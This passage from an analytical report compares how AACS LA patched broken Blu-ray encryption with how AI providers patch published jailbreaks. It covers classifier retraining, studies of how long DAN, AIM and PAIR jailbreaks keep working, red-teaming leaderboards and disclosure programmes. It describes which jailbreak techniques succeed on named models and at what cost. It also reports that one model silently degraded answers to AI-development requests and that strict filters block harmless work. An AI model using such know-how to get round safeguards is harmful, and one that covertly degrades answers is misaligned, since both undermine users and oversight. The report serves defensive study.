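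Many of the dates also come from forum posts, so a "release" date may be the day a customer first complained that a disc would not copy. A break does not always cover every disc, either. When SlySoft advertised its success against version 4, CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection* noted that support for all discs of that version would come only in a later release.

The same table gives a rough idea of how fast AACS LA made its repairs. SlySoft broke version 3 on 17 May 2007, and version 4 discs were on sale by 30 October at the latest, at most 166 days afterwards. Version 7 came out 159 days after version 4 was broken, and version 8 came out 137 days after version 7 was broken. If each new version was a response to the break before it, which the record does not establish, these three repairs took between four and a half and five and a half months, all longer than the first repair.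 SlySoft undid each repair in less than a week in every case where both dates are known. Version 9 came about a week after version 8, too soon to be a response to a break of version 8, and AACS LA may have issued it for a routine reason, such as the expiry of old shared keys.

### BD+

Blu-ray had a second defence, BD+, which HD DVD lacked. A BD+ disc carries a small program, which the player runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the player. The program can check the player for tampering and restore parts of the picture that the studio has scrambled. Because the program is on the disc, a studio can change it for each title without changing anyone's keys. Bender (2008), in *SlySoft cracks first generation BD+ encryption schemes*, traced BD+ to the company Cryptography Research and wrote that Fox was the only studio using it. *BD+ encryption cracked already* (2007) reported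 that by 1 November 2007, when only two films were known to carry BD+, some users of AnyDVD HD were already copying them, although SlySoft's code seemed incomplete. SlySoft announced full support on 19 March 2008. If the earlier reports were wrong, BD+ had lasted at least 139 days, far longer than any MKB that SlySoft is recorded as opening in those years. Bender found that *Robocop* and *Sunshine* still caused problems, and that the newest title, *Hitman*, for which Fox had written a new program, was still fully protected.

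### Blu-ray and 4K discs today

AACS LA has continued to issue new MKBs, reaching version 82 by 2026. For ordinary Blu-ray discs, this has made little difference to people who copy them. According to a January 2026 post in *Public KeyDB Disc Submissions*, a thread on the forum of the copying program MakeMKV, the program uses built-in device or processing keys to open discs with any MKB from version 1 to version 81, without needing a key for the particular title. Revocation is meant to counter this kind of break, but nineteen years after the first round the program's makers still had working keys for nearly every version.

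Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K format, uses a newer generation of the scheme, AACS 2. *Out of Date Keys?*, another thread on the forum, quotes an announcement that MakeMKV fully supports the later AACS 2.1, but the program needs a separate key for each 4K title. In 2026 the owner of a new 4K edition of *The Elephant Man* reported in *Public KeyDB Disc Submissions* that MakeMKV recognised the disc but could not decrypt it because nobody had supplied the key. The wait can be short. In February 2024 Someguy1234 (2024) announced that keys were arriving for users who had been waiting a week and a half or two weeks. One forum post is weak evidence of the typical delay, and even two weeks covers some of a new film's best-selling period.

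To get a key, users upload data from a disc they own, and the program later downloads the key. This looks much like the key-serving website that Halderman described in 2007. If the 4K keys come from a similar arrangement, the attackers have gone back to distributing title keys, as they did in January 2007. They may have chosen this because AACS LA would have to trace the source of the keys before it could block that source with a new MKB.

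## What a provider changes after a jailbreak is published

AACS LA had essentially one repair for a leaked key, which was to put a new Media Key Block on future discs. The provider of a deployed model has more options because it controls the model, the filters around it and its customers' accounts.

| Repair | What the provider needs | What changes | Speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
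| Blocking the exact text | The published prompt | A filter in front of the model | Very fast, because it needs no training | Rewordings |
| Changing the model's instructions | A few examples | Text that the model reads along with each prompt | Very fast, for the same reason | Prompts that also get past the new instructions |
| Retraining a safety classifier | Examples, generated variants and harmless requests | The classifier | Often 1 to 10 days | Jailbreaks unlike the training examples |
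| Retraining the model | Examples paired with refusals | The model's parameters | Often months | Jailbreaks unlike the training examples, and older snapshots |
| Sending blocked requests to a weaker model | A classifier and a second model | Which model answers | Immediate, once both are running | Whatever the classifier misses |
| Suspending accounts | Logs that show who used the jailbreak | Who can use the model | Immediate, once the provider has found the account | Everyone else who has read the jailbreak |

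Suspending an account is the closest of these to revocation, since it shuts out one customer and leaves the rest alone. It makes sense against someone who uses a jailbreak persistently. But anyone can copy a published jailbreak, and a suspended user may open another account. The provider also has to notice the misuse. When Anthropic, which makes Claude, launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. A provider can also restrict an account without closing it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exempting vetted customers from some of the classifiers' blocks because of the work they do, and the company reserves the right to turn the blocks back on if it finds misuse.

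To retrain the model, the provider adds examples of the jailbreak to the training data, each with a refusal as the correct answer. This acts directly on the model's learned tendency to refuse, though it may not remove the underlying weakness. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) reports that retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A classifier is much smaller, and the provider can replace it far more often. Because it is separate from the model, the provider can put a new classifier in front of an old snapshot without changing the snapshot.

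### Repairing a classifier

A safety classifier gives each prompt or reply a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. To repair one after a jailbreak, the provider goes through five steps:

1. Collect examples of the jailbreak from the place where somebody published it, from users' reports or from the provider's own logs.
2. Generate variants. A classifier that has seen one example may learn little more than its wording, so the provider has a language model write many prompts in the same style with different harmful requests.
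3. Retrain the classifier on these variants together with ordinary harmless requests, so that it learns to tell them apart.
4. Test it on jailbreaks and harmless requests that were not in the training data, and adjust the threshold if it blocks too many of the harmless ones.
5. Deploy it in place of the old classifier.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this procedure in *Rapid Response*. They took six known jailbreaking strategies and three models, GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight ones, each with a classifier that checked its inputs. They gave the defence as few as one successful example of each strategy and generated 1,000 variants per strategy. Then they measured how often new attacks succeeded. Some used the same strategy to make other harmful requests, and others altered the strategy, as an attacker might after finding that the original no longer worked.

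Retraining the classifier on one example per strategy, plus generated variants, cut the success rate of the familiar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of the altered ones by a factor of more than 15. Much of this reduction came from the variants. After retraining on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting both kinds together, compared with about 1.3% after retraining with 1,000 variants per strategy. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less, since replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut the success rate by only about 40%.

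The researchers also tested two of the quicker repairs, text blocking and changed instructions. For text blocking, a language model wrote search patterns, each of which can match a whole family of similar prompts. After one example, the patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than the retrained classifier did. A filter for one exact text would presumably do worse still. For changed instructions, a language model wrote a short passage for the system to add to the end of each user's prompt. Without generated variants, this worked better than either the patterns or the retrained classifier. Adding variants improved it very little, and the classifier overtook it. A provider with a single example and no time might therefore change the instructions first and replace the classifier later.

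These results are a best case in some respects. The researchers already had successful jailbreaks, correctly labelled, whereas a provider first has to find them. They also chose the altered attacks in advance, so none was designed to get past the repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repair works may be able to design attacks that evade it. They add that a fast repair is of limited use if a single harmful answer can do serious damage, because the damage may come first.

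### Keeping up with new attacks

A classifier gets worse over time if it isn't updated, even when no famous jailbreak appears. Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, all dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

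They then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels because having people label each week's prompts would be very expensive. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, this reduced the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining with correct labels for every prompt.

The detector learned from its own labels, which could have led it to repeat its mistakes. It avoided this because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector could still recognise nearly all of the following week's attacks. It also needed enough correctly labelled data at the start. With only one week of such data and monthly retraining, it did no better than a detector that was never retrained.

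The slow change may be partly due to how the researchers built the collection. They made 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts by drawing repeatedly from 76 texts on one website, favouring popular and rising ones, and attaching a different harmful request each time, so the same texts came up week after week. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

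Weekly retraining did badly against new kinds of attack. The researchers tested two types of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the collection, and the detector caught 14% of the prompts that drew a harmful reply for one type and 10% for the other. A second, slower system caught 79% and 51%. It looks for prompts that have already produced a harmful reply, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and combines the jailbreak with ten other requests that the model ought to refuse. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak. This system wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, which is a high rate for automatic blocking, but it could pass its finds to human analysts as examples for repairing the faster detector.

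### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-documented classifiers of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a written set of rules about which content is harmful and which is allowed. A language model uses the rules to write training examples, so the provider can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new data. One classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the reply while the model is writing it. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that the prototype refused too many requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

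In May 2025 Anthropic put classifiers of this type on a new model, Claude Opus 4, to block help with biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one or two hours, though deploying it can take days. The company expected to make such adjustments within 1 to 10 days in many cases. If an attack exposed a fundamental weakness, it might need a new type of defence, which would take weeks to months. The choice of response depends partly on how widely known the jailbreak is, how much of the model's ability it preserves, and how much the repair would inconvenience legitimate users.

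These are estimates of what Anthropic can do, and a log of actual repairs would be better evidence. Still, ten days is a tenth of the patch time for the first AACS processing key. Most of that time was apparently a notice period for player makers, and Anthropic has no such period.

Anthropic also tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a system's safeguards at the developer's invitation. It sorted the prompts by date, generated variants from the older half, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%, about a 20-fold reduction, which is much closer to Peng and colleagues' result for altered attacks than to their result for familiar ones. This test is more realistic because the later attacks came from people who kept changing their methods. But those people had been attacking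 the old classifier, so the test doesn't show how long the new one would have withstood them.

The slower type of repair came later. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the original design had a structural weakness because the classifier that checked replies could not see the prompt, and some replies look harmless unless one knows what the user asked. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. This was safer but cost 50% more to run, so they added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger one.

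In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. As the main model writes, it produces a large set of internal numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness. Because the model already calculates these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model, the researchers estimate that it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, the larger classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. However, a probe works only with the model whose internal numbers it uses, so a provider needs a different one for each model.

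Red-teamers attacked each version by trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Red-teaming queries | Serious attacks found | Running cost (first version = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
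|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in security is harder to judge because so few attacks succeeded. At the first version's rate, red-teamers would have found about four serious attacks in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could be partly luck. No red-teamer found a jailbreak that got either of the last two versions to answer all eight questions. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

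The final version refused 0.05% of traffic when run alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, compared with 0.38% for the system published in early 2025. The researchers' own version of the old design already refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement doesn't come from the new design.

### What a wider block costs

Suppose a model receives 10 million harmless requests a day. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly block 10,000 of them. If the model also receives 1,000 jailbreak attempts that day and the classifier stops 997, more than nine out of ten blocks are still mistakes, because harmless requests are so much more common.

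The provider can catch more jailbreaks by lowering the detector's threshold, but this also blocks many more harmless requests. Without retraining, the detector tested by Piet and colleagues caught 95.8% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 98.0% at a rate of 1%. With the traffic in this example, the lower threshold would stop 22 more jailbreaks a day and block 90,000 more harmless requests. A detector retrained weekly caught 99.7% without any increase in false positives. Retraining is the better repair once the provider has suitable examples, and a lower threshold is mainly useful until then.

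False positives also affect some users more than others, which an average rate doesn't show. When Anthropic tested its retrained classifier in 2025, false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A biology student might notice the increase every day, even though most customers never would. Anthropic thought it could reduce the problem by adding harmless biology questions to the training data.

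Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it believes are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin makes the classifier less likely to miss a harmful request and gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get a request just past the classifier, but if that request was in the safety margin, the attacker has gained little that is dangerous.

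Anthropic divides computer security requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a network, which may be a crime or a professional security test. Low-risk dual uses include finding software flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow many of these but blocks a large fraction as part of the margin. The last category is benign work such as debugging, some of which also falls within the margin by mistake.

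Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any of its earlier models. At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including both correct and mistaken blocks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gives the question "What is protein?" as an example. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined the classifiers to deal with new threats. Soon afterward, a classifier update aimed at one reported jailbreak also flagged more harmless coding requests.

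To soften the effect, Anthropic sends most blocked requests to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. This doesn't catch any additional jailbreaks, but users whose harmless questions trigger the classifier still get an answer, so the provider can let it block more borderline requests. At launch, Fable 5 instead silently gave worse answers to requests for help with developing leading AI models. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and switched to the visible fallback for these requests too. Silent changes would also make patch times harder to measure, because a tester could not easily distinguish a blocked jailbreak from a poor answer.

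A provider can narrow a block in much the same way that it widens one. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and then checked that it still caught harmful requests. This took several weeks, longer than the 1 to 10 days that Anthropic had given for a quick repair, probably because the rules themselves had to change. In the company's tests, the updated classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Requests for professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

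## How long published jailbreaks keep working

Anthropic expects a quick repair to take 1 to 10 days, but measuring how long a published jailbreak keeps working requires testing it repeatedly. Researchers did this with OpenAI's GPT models in 2023 and early 2024. Since then, testers have mostly studied how much work it takes to find a jailbreak that still works.

A published jailbreak prompt and its underlying technique keep working for different lengths of time. The prompt is a particular text, while the technique is the idea behind it, such as giving the model a character to play. A provider can block the text and leave the idea working. A third quantity falls between these two, and all three have counterparts in the history of AACS.

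| For models | For AACS |
|---|---|
| How long one prompt works | How long one published key opens new discs |
| How long a technique works | How long a way of extracting keys from players works |
| How long testers need to find a new break | How long attackers need to open discs with a new MKB |

### Old prompts on newer versions of GPT

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the largest early test in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They grouped similar prompts into families and took five from each of the 11 main families. They combined each of these 55 prompts with 390 questions that OpenAI's policy forbade and ran each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller families.

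OpenAI still offered three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, so the researchers could compare them directly. The table gives the share of attempts that got a real answer.

| Snapshot | No jailbreak | 55 main prompts, average | Best of the 55 | 129 other prompts, average | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
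| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Success rates changed little between March and June. By November, 39 of the 55 main prompts (71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time. Three of the 129 other prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Two of those came from Discord and one from a website.

The rate in the "no jailbreak" column stayed level, so in November a forbidden question was more likely to be answered without a jailbreak than with one. The no-jailbreak rate is high because the list included political campaigning and legal advice, which GPT-3.5 usually helped with anyway, though it almost never helped with fraud. Shen and colleagues then attached the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, and the November snapshot refused those too. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed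 safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text, whatever the question.

Such a safeguard is vulnerable to rewording. Misspelling 5% of the words raised the average success rate of the main prompts from 10% to 39%, and translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised it to 34%. The researchers needed between seven and ten tries, on average, to find a rewording that worked better than the original. Many of these altered prompts worked again, whereas changing one digit of a revoked AACS key does not produce a working key.

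In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested AIM, the most popular prompt on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for jailbreaks. They combined it with 100 sensitive questions and labelled every reply by hand. Between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models, AIM's success rate fell from 78% to 31% on GPT-4, but only from 100% to 96% on GPT-3.5.

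The fall on GPT-4 doesn't prove that OpenAI had patched AIM. The share of the same questions that GPT-4 answered without any jailbreak also fell, from 21% in March to 5% in June, so the company may have made the model more cautious in general.

Two further results suggest caution about the exact percentages. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), Chu, Liu and colleagues got AIM past GPT-4 on 62% of their own 160 questions, twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found, apparently on the same June snapshot. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) reports that hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 77.2%, 66.1% and 51.3% of the time on the three GPT-3.5 snapshots that Shen and colleagues used. By November, these jailbreaks kept about two-thirds of their success rate, while Shen and colleagues' prompts kept about a seventh. The same update can look like a thorough repair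 or a partial one, depending on the prompts, the questions and the rule for what counts as an answer.

Later versions of a model aren't always better protected, either. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) found in *Robustness Over Time* that the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks less well than the November 2023 snapshot, and they saw similar reversals in some open-weight Llama and Qwen models. An experiment with a small Qwen model suggests one possible reason. After extra safety training, the model resisted 86% of attacks from one automated method, up from 17%, but its score on a sentiment test with deliberately misleading wording fell from 84% to 52%. A developer that later tries to recover such losses might unintentionally weaken the protection.

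### What a retest can date

If a prompt worked at one test and failed at the next, it was patched between the two, so the test dates give a lower and an upper bound on the patch time. A prompt published on 1 May 2023, for example, might have worked on the snapshot of 13 June and failed on that of 6 November. If each snapshot matches what users had on its date, that prompt was patched between 43 and 189 days after publication. AACS LA took 100 days to revoke the first processing key, so the prompt could have lasted a shorter or a longer time than the key.

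Older prompts can settle the comparison. Shen and colleagues traced one of their main families of jailbreak prompts to a Reddit post of 8 January 2023. Any prompt from that day that still worked on the June snapshot had lasted at least 156 days. If a prompt still works at the last test, only its minimum lifespan is known, because nobody knows when or whether it will be patched.

How precisely a jailbreak's lifespan can be measured depends on the time between tests. The last two snapshots were 146 days apart, but Chu and colleagues retested a set of jailbreaks every two weeks in early 2024. They saw a sharp change on GPT-3.5 on 16 February, when prompts written by people, including AIM, largely stopped working, as did most methods that disguise the request by encoding or translating it.

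That change happened because OpenAI switched its default snapshot. On 16 February, programs that requested GPT-3.5 without naming a version began getting the January 2024 snapshot instead of the June 2023 one. OpenAI had offered a more resistant snapshot since November, so customers who had chosen it themselves could have had better protection 102 days before the default changed.

AIM, a well-known prompt on JailbreakChat, was public by the end of May 2023, because the site added no prompts after that month. It succeeded 96% of the time on the June snapshot of GPT-3.5, which remained the default until 16 February 2024. For programs that used the default, AIM's patch time was therefore at least 261 days, more than two and a half times that of the processing key. Few people would have called this an emergency, since AIM mostly produced offensive or unwise text from a model with limited abilities.

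Several things can still go wrong with such dates:

- **The start.** Discord users sometimes asked one another not to spread a prompt, to keep it from being noticed. One family took 142 days to travel from Discord to Reddit, and its patch time depends on which appearance counts as publication.
- **The age of the prompt.** Some prompts in the collection were newer than the snapshots. If somebody wrote a prompt in September 2023, its success on the March snapshot says nothing about how long it lasted.
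- **Time online.** Shen and colleagues note that one highly effective prompt had been online for more than 240 days. They measured its success on snapshots from March 2023, so this doesn't mean that it worked on the newest model throughout.
- **Silent updates.** Chu and colleagues write that providers commonly improve safety without release notes. They saw small changes in GPT-3.5 even after February, when its version name stayed the same.

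A provider could clear up most of this uncertainty by publishing the date of each repair. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which covers the risks and safeguards of models released in 2026, instead describes a procedure. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests it again, and it runs automated attacks continuously while the model is in service. Before release, it had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks. This is far more organised than anything visible in 2023, but outsiders can't tell from it when a particular jailbreak stopped working. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call for regular statistics on how long fixes take.

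Even a dated record of a repair would need to name the product as well as the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card update published on 6 August, says that ChatGPT's paying users were getting a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol that day, while Codex, the company's coding product, kept the July version. A tester who found in August that a jailbreak had failed on "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have to say whether the test was run in ChatGPT or Codex.

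### Techniques outlast the prompts that use them

The best-known early jailbreaks were versions of a prompt called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compares successive versions. The older ones had low success rates, which the paper attributes to OpenAI recognising and banning them, while the newest succeeded in all 200 attempts. Each version worked for a limited time, but people kept the method working by rewriting the prompt.

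Software can also rewrite jailbreak prompts. On the three GPT-3.5 snapshots where the success rate of hand-written prompts declined from 77% to 51%, the automated method in *All in How You Ask for It* stayed above 80% because it produced new prompts for each version. Chu and colleagues saw a similar contrast in February 2024, when the success rates of the hand-written prompts fell sharply but those of three automated methods remained fairly stable. One of these methods was PAIR, in which a language model proposes a prompt, reads the target's response and tries again.

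PAIR still worked on many models about two years after it was published. *aiXamine* (2026) compares many models and scores their resistance to PAIR and to a set of older fixed techniques separately, with 100 meaning complete resistance.

| Model | Older fixed techniques | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |

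Grok 4.1 and Claude 4.5 would have looked equally safe to a tester who tried only the fixed techniques, but Claude 4.5 scored higher against PAIR. The high scores of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 also show that a technique can lose its effectiveness, at least on some models, though on the others PAIR had already kept working much longer than any of the prompts it produced. Two open-weight Qwen models did better still, scoring 98 and 99 against PAIR, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse, so their resistance to PAIR gives much less protection.

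The most direct evidence from 2026 comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published by FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley. The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, most of them taken from papers, code repositories, forums and chat groups. They rebuilt the blocks from scratch because they expected providers to have patched the exact prompts that were widely circulated. In their experience, the underlying mechanism still works in a newly written prompt.

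The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. In July 2026 the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-made ones on four leading models. The requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field. This is a looser standard than requiring success in all five, though many of the expert combinations worked in three or more.

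| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

More than three-quarters of the expert combinations broke Grok 4.5 and nearly half broke Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the experts had not designed them for either model. Random and expert combinations tended to succeed in the same fields, which suggests that the experts exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new ones.

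If 1,000 random tries produce no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. The expert results make that many unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller number. The team also left out methods that adapt to a model's answers, such as PAIR, which most models handled worst in the *aiXamine* tests. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, somebody has since found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the zero success rates show that two companies had blocked a large set of public techniques, not only the published wordings. Their previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, passed the same test.

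The improvement from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 was less complete. Ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A user who knew only that a biology jailbreak had stopped working might have wrongly concluded that the company had blocked the technique, but the same kind of attack still worked for explosives and computer intrusion.

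The AACS equivalent of a jailbreak technique is a method for extracting keys from a player program. Revoking WinDVD's keys did not stop the method from working. A maker that also restructured its program might defeat the method in its own product, but attackers could then turn to another maker's player, since any player's keys opened the same films. By contrast, a jailbreaker who switches from Claude to Grok gets Grok's answers, which may not be as useful.

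### How long it takes to find a new break

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in cooperation with their developers, measures how long its experts must work to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart, both with safeguards against biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and more than seven hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

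The 40-fold increase may not be a rate of progress, because the institute doesn't name the two systems and they may come from different companies. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's testing team, says that one company's latest model might take 30 minutes to jailbreak and another's five hours. The time varies even more with the subject of the request. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones, because its developer had concentrated its effort on biology.

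Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and additional training. Greater capability alone does not explain it. In data from a public attack competition, differences in models' general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies also calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". His team gets better at finding jailbreaks as developers get better at stopping them, so the same seven hours may represent a stronger defence one year than the year before. A novice would presumably need much longer than his team.

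FAR.AI measures the same quantity in money, as the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak with its own toolkit (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could give only a lower limit of about $14,000. These are the costs of undirected random search. An expert would spend less on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and someone without the toolkit would first have to build one.

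The hours or dollars spent finding a jailbreak do not predict how long it will take to patch. A provider might take months to patch a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, or an afternoon to patch one that took ten minutes. But if finding a jailbreak takes seven hours and patching it takes ten days, a determined team could find the next one long before the provider had patched the last. Making jailbreaks take much longer to find would help the provider more than patching each one a few days sooner.

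For AACS, the comparable figure is the number of calendar days between the release of a new MKB and its first recorded break, which ranged from less than zero (the break came before the release) to about 198. Nobody knows how many hours of work those days included, and some breaks relied on earlier work, as with SlySoft's reserved key. The institute's two tests differ in the same way. Its experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes by finding and applying a weakness that was already public, so most of the work had been done before the test began. They had to develop a new jailbreak for the later system, so only that test's seven hours measure how long developing one takes.

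## How jailbreaks are reported, graded and given deadlines

A provider may find some jailbreaks in its own traffic or testing, but outsiders find others. In 2026, outsiders had few good places to report them.

### Where to send a report

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Mainly help with biological and similar weapons | Nothing about the jailbreak without the company's consent |
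| Anthropic's open cyber channel | Anyone | Help with cyberattacks from Fable 5 | The findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Email to a safety team | Anyone | Any jailbreak | Often unclear |
| Feedback buttons in the product | Any user | One particular reply | Anything |
| Social media | Anyone | Anything | Everything, at once |

Only the first route pays. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its classifiers, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. It gives accepted applicants a list of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the current classifiers, and they try to get the model to answer. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one Anthropic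 has already fixed.

This secrecy also hides how long patches take. A participant who reported a jailbreak in May and saw it stop working in June could not publish either date without consent. By contrast, most of the dates in the AACS record come from keys and complaints that people posted on open forums.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise these agreements from experience. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. They quote OpenAI's terms as covering "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Under either company's agreement, they argue, it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. They accept that publishing a jailbreak before it is repaired could help criminals, but they object that the agreements set no end date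 for the silence and make no exception for telling governments or other affected developers. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is repaired or a fixed waiting period has passed.

Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks already works much like this. It requires no NDA, and a finder may report the same jailbreak to other companies. But it pays nothing and covers only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set it up after Fable 5 was suspended over the US government's concern about cyber jailbreaks. The channel may also be open because people who look for software flaws generally expect to publish them eventually.

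For other jailbreaks, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives an email address and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. The policy mainly covers ordinary security flaws in the company's systems, and it excludes adversarial testing of models. For reports it covers, Anthropic promises to send an acknowledgement within three business days and to use its "best efforts" to finish the investigation promptly, but it sets no deadline for a repair.

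### Companies that take no jailbreak reports

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability-reporting programmes they have. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, these programmes focus on problems such as stolen company data or access to other people's accounts.

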